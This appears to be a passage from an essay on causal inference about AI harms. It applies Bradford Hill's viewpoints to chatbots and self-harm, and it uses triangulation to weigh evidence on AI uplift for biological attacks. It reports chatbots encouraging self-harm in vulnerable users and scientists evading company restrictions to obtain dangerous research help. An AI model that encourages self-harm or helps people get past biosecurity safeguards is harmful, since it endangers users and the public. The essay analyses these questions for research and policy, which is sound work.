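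These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers and a working laboratory. The novices in the Active Site trial had a laboratory but little instruction, and their low success rate is fairly strong evidence that eight weeks of practice alone is not enough for most people. Better AI could still help, since some of the failures came from choosing the wrong materials. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks and that physical work remains a substantial barrier, though they cite an analysis according to which the barrier is overstated.

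Persistence may matter as much as skill. Using past terrorist plots and other evidence, Righetti estimates that of the people who would spend a month on such a weapon, about 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. If AI cut the time a novice needs to learn the work from a year to three months, four times as many would-be attackers would persist long enough to learn it, even if they could all eventually have learned it without AI. A trial that gives every participant eight weeks cannot measure this effect.

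Jia and colleagues probably underestimate how hard it is to learn laboratory work alone, but their advice does not depend on that. Even if a lack of hands-on skill stops most novices today, it could stop fewer as models improve. It also does not stop people who already have the skill, such as the trained scientists Anthropic found using its models for sensitive research. Screening DNA orders could stop some attackers in either group.

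## Applying Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints to AI harm

Cohorts, natural experiments and incident records can all link an AI output to an injury without showing whether the output caused it. Austin Bradford Hill addressed the same problem in medicine in *The Environment and Disease* (1965), a lecture to specialists in occupational medicine. He described nine aspects of an association to consider before deciding that causation is its most likely explanation.

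Hill avoided the philosophy of causation and said that the decisive question for preventive medicine is whether changing the exposure would change how often the harm occurs. He thought that none of his nine "viewpoints" could prove or disprove causation and that none was indispensable. He meant them to help people decide whether another explanation fits the facts equally well or better.

Later writers turned the viewpoints into "criteria", and some still misreport them. Hill made no exception for temporality, although a cause does have to precede its effect. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, a 2026 review, incorrectly states that he made one.

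Hill also assumed that investigators had already observed an association that was "perfectly clear-cut" and too large to attribute to chance. *The Bradford Hill Criteria* (2013), a law article, says that courts and scientists often forget this condition. Much of the evidence on AI harm does not meet it, because a collection of cases with no comparison group cannot show an association.

### Strength, specificity and gradient

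These three viewpoints mainly test for confounding. As Cornfield showed, only a strong hidden factor could explain a strong association, and Hill thought such a factor should be easy to notice. Hill's oldest example was cancer of the scrotum, which even in the early twentieth century killed chimney sweeps at about 200 times the rate of men who did not work with tar or oil. He preferred to use the ratio of death rates to judge causes and the difference between them to count victims. In the London cholera epidemic of 1854, houses that got polluted water from one company had only 71 deaths per 10,000 houses, but that was 14 times the rate in houses that got cleaner water from a rival.

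Hill warned against dismissing weak associations, since few people who carry the meningococcus bacterium get meningitis from it. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) points out that the size of a risk ratio also depends on how common other causes are. If a chatbot adds 6 cases of self-harm per 100,000 people, the risk ratio is 1.25 where 24 cases would have happened anyway, but only 1.01 where 600 would have. Harm to psychiatric patients can therefore look weaker than the same amount of harm to healthy people. For AI, the most useful ratio would compare people who received a particular kind of reply with similar people who received a different kind.

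Specificity means that an exposure is associated with one kind of harm and not others. Hill described about 1,000 workers and pensioners at a nickel refinery in South Wales. Over ten years, 16 died of lung cancer, when about one such death was expected, and 11 died of nasal cancer, when fewer than one was expected. Deaths from causes other than cancer were close to normal, whereas poverty or heavy drinking would probably have raised them too. But Hill did not insist on specificity, because many causes have several effects. Contaminated milk, for example, spread scarlet fever, diphtheria and typhoid.

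Negative controls make better use of the same idea. *Causal criteria and counterfactuals; nothing more (or less) than scientific common sense* (Phillips and Goodman, 2006) gives the example of helmets, which should prevent head injuries but not broken legs. If helmet wearers also break fewer legs, they may just be more careful. Researchers could similarly compare self-harm with drunken accidents among people who received bad replies about self-harm. Distress can lead to both, so if self-harm rose but drunken accidents did not, distress would be a less likely explanation.

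A gradient exists when harm rises with exposure, as lung cancer did with cigarette smoking. Hill thought this added a great deal to the case against smoking. With chatbots, a gradient can easily mislead because distress can increase use. Suppose 10,000 people use a harmless chatbot, and 1,000 of them are distressed. In a year, 10% of the distressed users and 1% of the others harm themselves, however much they use it. If the distressed users use the chatbot more, heavy users will have a higher rate of self-harm even though the chatbot causes none of it.

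| Use | Not distressed | Distressed | Cases of self-harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 6,000 | 200 | 80 | 1.3% |
| Moderate | 2,000 | 300 | 50 | 2.2% |
| Heavy | 1,000 | 500 | 60 | 4.0% |

Heavy users could have three times the risk of light users, with moderate users in between, even if the chatbot had hurt nobody, because distressed people may use it more. A harmful chatbot might also show no gradient. Parikh and colleagues suggest that moderate use could be beneficial and extreme use harmful, and a single reply at a bad moment might do more damage than months of chatting. Counting harmful replies would measure dose better than counting hours of use, provided that something other than the user's distress, such as a software update, determined how many each user received.

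### Consistency, temporality and experiment

Hill considered an association consistent if different researchers had found it in different places, circumstances and times. Repetition makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't remove an error that every study shares. Hill gave the example of comparing patients admitted for ulcer and hernia operations. A man whose wife has just left him can postpone a hernia operation but not treatment for a perforated ulcer, so the ulcer patients will report more recent domestic crises however often researchers repeat the study. Similarly, if depressed people everywhere turn to chatbots, surveys in ten countries will all show an association between chatbot use and depression. Hill gave more weight to similar results from different kinds of study.

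Studies can find different results without contradicting each other. Shimonovich and colleagues explain this with "causal pies", sets of components that together are enough to produce an outcome. For example, a harmful reply might lead to self-harm only in someone who is also depressed and isolated. A study of contented users would then find no effect, while a study of depressed, isolated patients would find one.

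Temporality tests for reverse causation. Chat logs date every message, so researchers can often easily show that a harmful reply came before an injury. But vulnerable users are already at risk, so researchers also need to know whether these users got worse after the reply, and by more than similar people who didn't receive one.

Hill used "experiment" to mean any change that might prevent the harm, even one not planned as research. The nickel refinery changed some of its processes in 1923, and when Doll followed up the workers, nobody who had joined after that year had developed nasal cancer. Hill thought such evidence could be the strongest of all, because removing something merely correlated with the harm should not reduce it.

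A natural test for chatbots would use ChatGPT's improved replies to suicidal users during 2025, when the estimated share of undesirable replies fell from 60% to 8%. If undesirable replies had been causing much self-harm, self-harm should have fallen among these users relative to similar users of products that did not improve. The effects of withdrawing a chatbot are harder to interpret, because losing it can itself cause distress. According to *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, this danger may be greater for people with delusional attachments.

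### Plausibility, coherence and analogy

A plausible mechanism makes an association less likely to be a fluke, but Hill was convinced that nobody should demand one. He recalled a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous to attribute a passenger's typhus to the vermin on an emigrant ship, although lice do spread typhus.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of trusting an association because they can think of a plausible explanation for it. Phillips and Goodman remark that researchers seem able to invent a biological explanation for any association, and psychological explanations are at least as easy to invent. *Technological folie à deux* proposes that chatbots' tendency to agree with users reinforces the beliefs of people who are isolated or have trouble testing their ideas against reality. This is plausible, but it is also plausible that chatbots prevent self-harm.

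In one theory of suicide, the belief that one is a burden to others contributes to the desire to die. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason they gave for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people. A chatbot might relieve such people by letting them confide in something they cannot burden, or it might keep them away from someone who would have helped. Both effects are plausible, so Bradford Hill's plausibility viewpoint gives no basis for choosing between them. Testing a step in the mechanism would be more informative, for example by randomly assigning people at low risk to a flattering or a neutral chatbot and measuring how sure they become of a mistaken belief.

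Coherence means a causal claim does not seriously conflict with other known facts. Checking for it can expose an association that is only an artefact of one kind of data. Suicide rates in the United States rose 37% between 2000 and 2018, as Varadarajan and colleagues note, and have stayed near record levels since. Chatbots cannot have caused that rise, but they could have caused some more recent deaths.

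An effect of chatbots on suicide would be visible in national rates only if it were large. Neuroscience News' *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2026) reports a survey of 1,500 young American adults, 34% of whom had used chatbots for mental health support. If those people had an average risk of suicide and chatbots raised it by 10%, the suicide rate among young adults would rise by 3.4%. The national suicide rate rose by more than that in an average two-year period between 2000 and 2018.

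Analogy lowers the amount of evidence needed to infer harm, but it doesn't test any particular rival explanation. After thalidomide and rubella had harmed unborn children, Hill thought doctors should accept weaker evidence that another drug or virus was harmful in pregnancy. For chatbots, the closest precedent is probably news coverage of celebrity suicides, after which suicides rise by an average of 13%. But a chatbot answers one person at a time, so it could be more dangerous than a news story or much safer. Researchers writing in Stuff (2026), a technology news site, mention a Los Angeles jury that held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features that led to a user's distress. This is a weak analogy because the verdict concerned one person and different products.

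### Chatbots and self-harm

The viewpoints are easier to judge when applied to a specific claim, such as the claim that chatbots contribute to self-harm in vulnerable users. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants who had considered suicide in the past year reported more AI behaviour that facilitated harm, and more reliance on AI, than other participants did. The benefits were similar in both groups. This suggests that the danger is concentrated among people with recent suicidal thoughts, but the survey compares two groups of chatbot users, so it can't show what would have happened without chatbots. People with suicidal thoughts are also more likely to bring up suicide, which gives a chatbot more chances to reply badly.

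The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That number is disturbing even if many of them misremembered or misread the reply, but it doesn't show how many were injured.

A few reports also describe people getting worse after a conversation. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* covers 28 patients at a Nigerian clinic, 12 of whom named AI as a source of stress. Three of those 12 said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after chatbot conversations in which they felt rejected or dismissed. The order of events is consistent with the chatbot causing harm, but three patients' recollections are very little evidence. These patients also described rejection, whereas in most theories of chatbot harm the cause is excessive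 agreement.

News coverage adds less evidence than the number of articles suggests. Researchers writing in Stuff examined 71 articles and found that they described only 36 cases. The articles concentrated on suicides and hospital admissions and often attributed these outcomes to the chatbot on limited evidence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* includes 119 academic articles, but many of these discuss possible harms or test chatbots' answers to invented patients, so they don't all estimate the same effect.

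There is better evidence that chatbots respond badly. Another review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, reports that none of 29 commercial chatbot agents met the standard for an adequate response to suicide risk. Chatbots agreed fairly well with experts when the risk was very high or very low but failed to distinguish the levels in between. Such tests should use the product people use. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* describes a March 2026 comparison in which five chatbots were asked 30 questions, both on their public websites and through the programming interfaces that software developers use.

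| Viewpoint | What the evidence shows | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | There is no reliable risk ratio for self-harm among vulnerable users. | Unknown |
| Consistency | Many reports agree, but most start from people who use chatbots or say they were harmed. | Weak |
| Specificity | No good negative control has separated the chatbot's effect from general distress. | Unknown |
| Temporality | Some people got worse after a harmful conversation, but distress also leads to use. | Moderate for some cases, weak overall |
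| Gradient | Heavier use goes with worse symptoms, which distress alone could explain. | Very weak |
| Plausibility | Chatbots have encouraged self-harm in real conversations. | Strong, though a benefit is plausible too |
| Coherence | National suicide trends neither support nor contradict the claim. | Neutral |
| Experiment | Trials of therapy chatbots tend to exclude people at high risk, and withdrawals cause distress of their own. | Unknown |
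| Analogy | Suicides rise after reports of celebrity suicides. | Moderate |

Chatbots have very probably contributed to some cases of self-harm, because they have encouraged it in people who were already considering it and have had millions of conversations with people at risk. The evidence does not show how often this happens, or whether chatbots harm more at-risk people than they help. The three viewpoints marked "unknown" could best distinguish an effect of chatbots from an effect of distress.

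### Why nobody should add up the scores

Savitz, Pearce and Rothman (2025), in *Hill's Considerations Are Not Causal Criteria*, warn against scoring the viewpoints and summing the scores, because no algorithm can establish causation. A total from such a table can be badly misleading. The harmless chatbot in the example above would satisfy six of the nine viewpoints. It has a risk ratio of about 3 and a smooth gradient, and every survey would find the same pattern. A harmful effect would also be plausible, fit national trends and have a precedent in media research. A single confounder, distress, produced the strength, consistency and gradient, so a total would count the same error three times.

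Formal rating systems can have the same weakness. Shimonovich and colleagues compared Hill's list with causal pies, causal diagrams and GRADE, a widely used method for rating medical evidence. GRADE starts observational studies at "low" certainty, the second-lowest of four levels. Reviewers can raise the rating by one level for a risk ratio between 2 and 5, and by another for a gradient. The evidence that the harmless chatbot causes harm would then be rated "high", the top level. A careful reviewer would lower the rating for risk of bias, but only after recognising that distress could explain the result.

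Causal diagrams make that easier. The researcher draws an arrow from each cause to its effects, including causes that nobody measured. In Shimonovich and colleagues' example, overcrowding leads both to drinking and to tuberculosis, so drinking could appear to cause tuberculosis even if it doesn't. Overcrowding also spreads head lice, but drinking does not. If drinkers still have more head lice after adjustment for overcrowding, the adjustment has not worked.

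Shimonovich and colleagues conclude that strength, temporality, plausibility and experiment remain useful, although strength must be judged against any confounding that might remain. They would replace specificity with negative controls and treat unexplained differences between studies as a warning. They think a dose-response gradient is less informative than people assume, and they find little use for coherence or analogy. Their conclusions seem right for chatbots, except that analogy may still help decide how cautious to be before good studies exist.

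Savitz, Pearce and Rothman go further and argue that newer methods do directly what Hill's list does indirectly. Hill treated a strong association as a hint that confounding was unlikely, whereas an analyst can now calculate how much confounding it would take to explain the association. In their view, a causal claim gains support gradually, as it withstands tests against rival explanations. Rothman and Greenland (2005) note in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that philosophers agree causal claims cannot be proved, so a checklist could not prove them.

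Phillips and Goodman defend the list as a lesson in scientific common sense. They suggest that anyone who writes "our research is the first to show" something should usually add that the finding is probably not true. They also agree with Höfler that the list becomes less useful as the causes become more complicated. Chatbot harm is a complicated case because chatbot use and distress influence each other. The list is still worth keeping as a set of prompts, because bias analysis can estimate the effect of a confounder only after someone has thought of it. A researcher who finds a gradient, for instance, can ask what else would produce it and what else should be true if the chatbot were responsible.

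### How much evidence an action needs

Hill ended the lecture by arguing that evidence should be judged on its merits alone, but that the amount needed before acting depends on the consequences of being wrong. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on "relatively slight" evidence, because the restriction would do little harm if the drug turned out to be safe. He would replace a suspect industrial oil on fair evidence, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or a fuel they liked.

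Let *p* be the probability that an exposure causes the harm, *B* the benefit of acting if it does, and *C* the cost of acting whether or not it does. Acting is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/*B*. If an action would prevent 100 units of harm and costs 2 units, a probability above 2% is enough. If it costs 60 units, the probability must be above 60%.

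By this standard, the present evidence easily justifies training chatbots not to encourage self-harm and requiring companies to release data on how often this happens. It is much too weak to justify banning chatbots for every adult. Demand for British mental health services has risen by 21% since 2016, and Stokel-Walker (2025), in *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise*, asks what would happen if the chatbots were turned off. However, most of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed were already receiving clinical care, so chatbots do not only fill gaps in care.

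Even modest safeguards can cause hidden harm. Varadarajan and colleagues found that the more serious people's problems were, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis to someone else. If chatbots alerted someone whenever a user mentioned suicide, the people at greatest risk might stop mentioning it. Companies should therefore measure a safeguard's effects after they introduce it. *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, recommends a similar approach to legislation, in which the state would act against extreme harms now, require transparency so that better evidence accumulates, and review each law's effects afterwards.

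### Acting before the mechanism is known

Hill did not think people had to know the mechanism of a harm before acting on it. The Welsh refinery had removed the danger before anyone knew which substance was responsible. Tempest-Walters (2026) uses the history of smoking research in *Toward AI epidemiology* to argue that AI governance can likewise proceed without understanding what happens inside a model. He proposes recording professionals' use of AI in a standard form that covers the task, the AI's recommendation, its reasons and whether the professional overruled it. A second AI model would score how well each recommendation follows official policy and how well the evidence supports it. An institution might then use low scores to spot trouble before anyone is hurt.

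Standard measurement is a sensible place to start. Researchers could not reliably link cholesterol to heart disease until laboratories measured cholesterol in the same way. In a small demonstration, the scoring model twice rated 57 treatment plans for patients with rheumatic diseases. It gave the same policy score 84% of the time and the same evidence score 81% of the time.

But the comparison with smoking is premature, because Doll and Hill counted deaths and this system has so far counted only disagreements with a guideline. In the demonstration, plans by a board of specialists scored slightly lower on evidence than GPT-4's plans, partly because the specialists relied on knowledge missing from the guideline given to the scoring model. Tempest-Walters acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the scores predict harm, and leaves that test to the last of three planned stages. The scoring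 model may also share the blind spots of the models it scores. The proposal by Parikh and colleagues is closer to epidemiology because it would follow people and measure their health.

*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position. It recommends that regulators specify the causal pathway behind each harm, so that they do not target a visible correlate and leave the cause alone. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we distinguish knowing how an exposure causes harm from knowing that it does. Regulators can often act without knowing how, but to prevent harm by changing the exposure, they need at least some evidence that it is a cause. How much evidence they need depends on the cost of the change.

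In the example of the harmless chatbot, limiting heavy use would prevent none of the 60 cases among heavy users and would take the chatbot away from 500 distressed people who may value it. The same statistics could still justify offering heavy users help. Their risk is three times that of light users, so heavy use helps in deciding whom to contact, even though the chatbot did not cause the risk.

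## Combining studies with different biases

Hill found an association more convincing when different kinds of study had produced it. Triangulation applies the same idea more deliberately, because researchers choose the designs for their different weaknesses. The name comes from surveying, in which people calculate a distance they cannot easily measure by taking measurements from other points. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define it as strengthening a causal conclusion by integrating results from several approaches whose main biases are different and largely unrelated. They set five conditions:

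1. Researchers compare at least two approaches, and ideally more, with different and unrelated sources of bias.
2. The approaches address the same underlying causal question.
3. The comparison allows for differences in when people were exposed and for how long.
4. Researchers state the main biases of each approach.
5. They also state, where they can, which way each bias probably pushes the result. Ideally, some biases push in opposite directions.

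The same type of bias can come from different sources. Confounding in a cohort study can come from unmeasured differences between people, while in a randomised trial it might come from staff who tamper with the random assignment, so the two studies are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer. Different designs can also share a source of bias. Lawlor and colleagues give the example of a trial of statins, which lower cholesterol, and a study of people whose genes act like a statin. If statins also affect the heart in some other way, both studies will misjudge the effect of cholesterol.

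### Why opposite biases help

Suppose a cohort study finds that heavy chatbot users have 1.6 times the usual risk of self-harm. Distressed people use chatbots more, so this figure is probably too high. A study of a chatbot ban gives a ratio of 1.3, which is probably too low because many users evaded the ban. If both guesses about bias are right, and chance played no part, the true ratio is between 1.3 and 1.6. Ten more cohort studies with the same bias would measure the 1.6 more precisely, but on their own they couldn't rule out a true ratio of 1.

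Running several statistical methods on one dataset has the same weakness as repeating the cohort study. If nobody recorded loneliness, then regression, matching and weighting will all leave it out, and their agreement cannot show whether loneliness explains the result. Lawlor and colleagues consider such comparisons useful for testing a model's assumptions but do not count them as triangulation. Two analyses of one dataset can still count if their biases differ, as when researchers add a negative control to an ordinary cohort analysis.

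### Breastfeeding and body weight

In one worked example, Lawlor and colleagues ask whether being breastfed lowers a person's later body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. Cohort studies, mostly of people of European origin, had found a lower average BMI in people who had been breastfed. Adjusting for the mother's BMI, smoking and social position shrank the difference. Better-off mothers in these populations breastfeed more, so any remaining confounding would probably exaggerate the benefit.

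Three other approaches helped to test this explanation:

- **Different countries:** Longer breastfeeding went with a lower BMI in a British cohort but not in five cohorts from poorer countries, where better-off mothers were no more likely to breastfeed, or were less likely.
- **A randomised trial:** Researchers in Belarus randomised 17,046 mothers to a programme promoting breastfeeding or to usual care. The programme greatly changed how mothers fed their babies, but the children's BMI was no different at six and a half or at eleven and a half.
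- **Negative controls:** In the same British cohort, breastfed children were less likely to be obese at seven. Their parents were also less likely to report pigeons getting into the home and more likely to report mice. Breastfeeding affects neither, and Lawlor and colleagues had predicted both patterns from the families' circumstances.

If the Belarusian programme had also encouraged healthier habits in general, it would have made breastfeeding look more beneficial, so that bias cannot explain the lack of an effect. But some mothers in both groups would have fed their babies the same way whatever the programme did, which shrinks any difference between the groups and could explain the result. The trial is therefore more convincing alongside the other results than alone. Studies comparing siblings were too small to help.

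Lawlor and colleagues conclude that breastfeeding has no meaningful effect on later BMI. They do not average the studies' results, because that would mean assuming that every study gives an unbiased estimate of the same effect.

### The evidence on biological attacks

Triangulation is an obvious method to try for estimating AI's effect on biological attacks, because nobody can measure it directly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on catastrophic risks as coming mainly from capability evaluations and expert assessments, with little real-world exposure. The causal question is whether access to AI makes a successful biological attack more likely than access to only the internet and other tools. In the table, benchmarks are standard sets of test questions for models, and the last column gives the likely error from using the evidence to answer that question.

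| Evidence | Question it answers | Main bias | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trials | Does AI help novices with practical work? | They last weeks, use models that soon become outdated, and provide a laboratory. | Too low for newer models, otherwise unclear |
| Computer-based trials | Does AI help novices solve written problems? | They leave out physical work. | Too high |
| Benchmarks | Can a model answer difficult questions alone? | They leave out physical work and the user's mistakes. | Too high for novices, unclear for experts |
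| Detected misuse | Who seeks AI's help with dangerous research, and what do they get? | Companies select the cases, and safeguards limit the help. | Unclear for frequency, too low for the help an unguarded model could give |
| Expert forecasts | How likely do informed people think an outbreak is? | Forecasters may misjudge the other evidence. | Unclear |

The Active Site trial's bias is the hardest to classify because Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. If AI helps with those steps, the trial missed part of AI's effect. If those steps stop most attackers regardless of AI, a gain in laboratory skill would matter less than the trial suggests. The models' age is a clearer source of bias, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several serious mistakes that the trial's models made.

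Benchmarks are biased because experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices in the Active Site trial could use o3 and other leading models, yet they were no more likely than the internet group to complete the core tasks.

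Data on detected misuse are biased in both directions. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable it found, not as typical misuse, so they may make dangerous use look more common than it is. But capable attackers hide their aims, so the company probably misses some of the worst cases. Only one of the published cases, which involved illicitly copying a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos.

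The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected cover more than attacks, because their outbreak question also included accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks. An outbreak could qualify by causing either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The forecasters also overestimated how much AI would help in the trial. Participants may have made a similar mistake. During the trial, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those who had AI became less convinced that it was helping.

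### What the evidence supports about sign and size

AI very probably makes some people better at parts of the work. Novices with AI did much better on written problems, and trained biologists wrote better plans with it. Laboratory results also tended to favor novices with AI, who succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. In the detected cases, skilled people wanted this help enough to evade restrictions.

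AI therefore probably raises the risk of an attack too, though this conclusion is less certain. It would be wrong if the people who want to attack gained nothing useful from AI, or if other obstacles stopped all of them anyway. The evidence also lacks the pattern that made the chatbot example convincing. The clearest positive results come from computer-based tests, which probably exaggerate the effect. The laboratory trial, which probably understates the effect of newer models, found no clear effect. The case would be much stronger if a trial with that bias had found a large benefit.

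Anthropic goes further than the trials in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where it says it thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic based these judgements on benchmarks and expert testing, so they should not count as separate evidence.

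The size of the effect is still uncertain. The laboratory trial makes it unlikely that 2025 models more than tripled novices' success on a typical task. The computer-based trial found a larger gain in accuracy, and forecasters thought a fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the risk of an outbreak. These figures measure different things, so they can't be meaningfully averaged.

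### Do the studies share a question?

The evidence does not strictly meet the second condition. The trials mostly tested novices, the detected cases involved working scientists, and the forecasts covered everyone. The models differed too. Chan and colleagues note that the size of any uplift may depend on how much the user already knows, so a result for one group may not apply to another.

Another example from Lawlor and colleagues shows how researchers can sometimes deal with such differences. It compares three estimates of how much lower blood pressure reduces heart disease. Drug trials followed people for an average of 4.6 years and cohort studies for 13.2 years, while studies of inherited differences in blood pressure covered about 55 years of life. The genetic studies found the largest benefit and the drug trials the smallest. Length of exposure explained this pattern better than bias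 did, because the known biases should have exaggerated the results of the trials and cohorts. Once researchers allowed for length of exposure, all three approaches supported the same causal claim.

The Active Site trial and the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues allow a similar comparison for novices. Both offered o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so the difference in their results is more likely to reflect the tasks than the models. Safeguards also differed, but only the Active Site trial had the filters off, which should have helped its participants. The comparison supports the narrow conclusion that models of 2025 helped novices more with written problems than with laboratory work. No similar comparison connects novices to the scientists Anthropic detected. Anyone combining the two would need a risk model and would have to defend its assumptions.

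### Evidence from the same few organisations

Many of these studies share funders, data or authors. The table of contents of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview lists expert testing, two uplift trials and automated benchmarks, and the misuse cases came from the company's own logs. Researchers at SecureBio helped write the computer-based trial and created one of its question sets. Other SecureBio researchers reanalysed the Active Site trial and argued that inexperience is a weak barrier. Luca Righetti was a senior author of the Active Site trial and built two of the risk models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund that trial and had a representative on its advisory board, although the funders had no authority over the design.

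Studies are less likely to all mislead in the same direction if their biases are independent than if they share a flaw. Suppose each of three designs has a 30% chance of making AI look dangerous through bias alone. If the biases are independent, all three will mislead 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If instead a single flaw with a 15% chance of occurring affects all three designs, and separate flaws make up the rest of each design's 30%, all three will mislead about 15% of the time.

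The computer-based trial used benchmark questions as its tasks, so if those questions test knowledge that matters little in practice, both the trial and the benchmarks will exaggerate AI's effect. Together they should count as only slightly more than one line of evidence. The forecasts are not independent either, since Parry and colleagues' forecasters lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk after seeing the Active Site results. Their estimates also converged, but by then the forecasters had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results.

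Studies that share funders or authors do not always share a bias. In the Active Site trial, an independent statistician randomised the participants, and the people scoring the samples did not know who had used AI, so a funder's hopes could hardly have changed the scores. A company's interests can also conflict, since it may want to show that a model is safe to sell or that it is powerful enough to need its safeguards. The best remedy for shared bias is evidence from independent sources. In a September 2026 review of the biological risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1, the outside reviewers, MCNAIR, encouraged Anthropic to develop new evaluations with third parties, run more studies with people, and conduct independent risk assessments.

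### Guessing the direction of a bias

The most serious objection is that the last column of the table contains guesses. Jia and colleagues and the sceptics, for example, disagree about how much laboratory inexperience holds attackers back. Someone who already believes AI is dangerous can dismiss a trial that found little effect as biased downwards, and a sceptic can dismiss an alarming benchmark as biased upwards. If people choose the directions of bias after seeing the results, triangulation can support almost any conclusion.

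*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (Treur, Lukas and colleagues, 2024) describes seven steps for planning the whole set of studies in advance. Researchers state the causal question, draw a diagram of the assumed causes, list the available data, and choose methods with different biases. They then write a more specific question for each method, set out how its biases could affect the answer, and record what they would expect to find if the effect were real and if it were not. Treur and colleagues recommend registering the plan publicly before the analysis.

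A study of whether longer education improves well-being compared four designs. The researchers said in advance that one design was probably too weak to reach statistical significance, so they would check only whether its result pointed the same way as the others. This commitment meant they could not later present the lack of significance as evidence against an effect, or ignore a result that pointed the other way.

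The forecasting study alongside the Active Site trial used a similar approach. Before anyone saw the results, forecasters predicted them and said how different outcomes would change their view of outbreak risk. Their median estimate of that risk was 0.3% if 5% of participants completed the core tasks and 1.3% if half did. Because they gave these estimates in advance, they would find it awkward to dismiss a high success rate as uninformative afterwards.

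Planning stops researchers from changing their guess about bias to suit the result, but it doesn't make the guess correct. They can avoid some of the guesswork by building the bias into the study design.

### A set of studies to commission

An evaluator could first ask whether a particular model, with its safeguards off, helps people with basic biology training complete harmless laboratory tasks. This question is narrow enough to answer. Two trials with opposite biases could then use the same tasks, and two other studies could examine real use and expert opinion.

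| Study | Built-in bias | Expected if AI helps a lot | Expected if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious trial:** AI users get no coaching, and the comparison group may email a scientist for help. | Too low | AI users may still do better. | There is no difference, or AI users do worse. |
| **Generous trial:** AI users get coaching and prize money, and the comparison group gets only the internet. | Too high | AI users do much better. | There is little difference. |
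| **Random sample of conversations:** outside scientists judge biology conversations from several companies. | Too low, because safeguards limit the help | Some users solve problems that had stopped them. | The help is mostly clerical. |
| **Split forecast:** half the forecasters see the trial results and half do not. | Unclear | Those who see the results raise their estimates. | Those who see the results lower them or leave them alone. |

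If the cautious trial found that AI made success 1.2 times as likely and the generous trial found that it made success twice as likely, the true figure for these tasks would probably lie between them. If the cautious trial found no difference, even the direction of AI's effect would remain uncertain. Each trial should include a negative control that AI can't help with, such as a simple manual task that everyone learns from the same video. If the coached group also did better on that task, the prize money would probably explain part of its advantage on the other tasks.

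The tasks should be easy enough that about 30% of people succeed without AI. Each trial would then need about 160 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%. Active Site spent $1.9 million on 153 people, so each trial would cost about $4 million if costs grew in proportion to the number of participants. Different organisations should run the trials, the conversation study and the forecasts, so that one team's mistake cannot affect them all.

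An evaluator who can fund only one trial should usually choose the generous one. If coached and well-motivated participants gain little from AI, with a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude a worrying benefit, then ordinary users with the same training probably gain little too, and the cautious trial is unnecessary. If the coached participants gain a lot, the evaluator has a good reason to fund the cautious trial and keep the safeguards on until it is finished.
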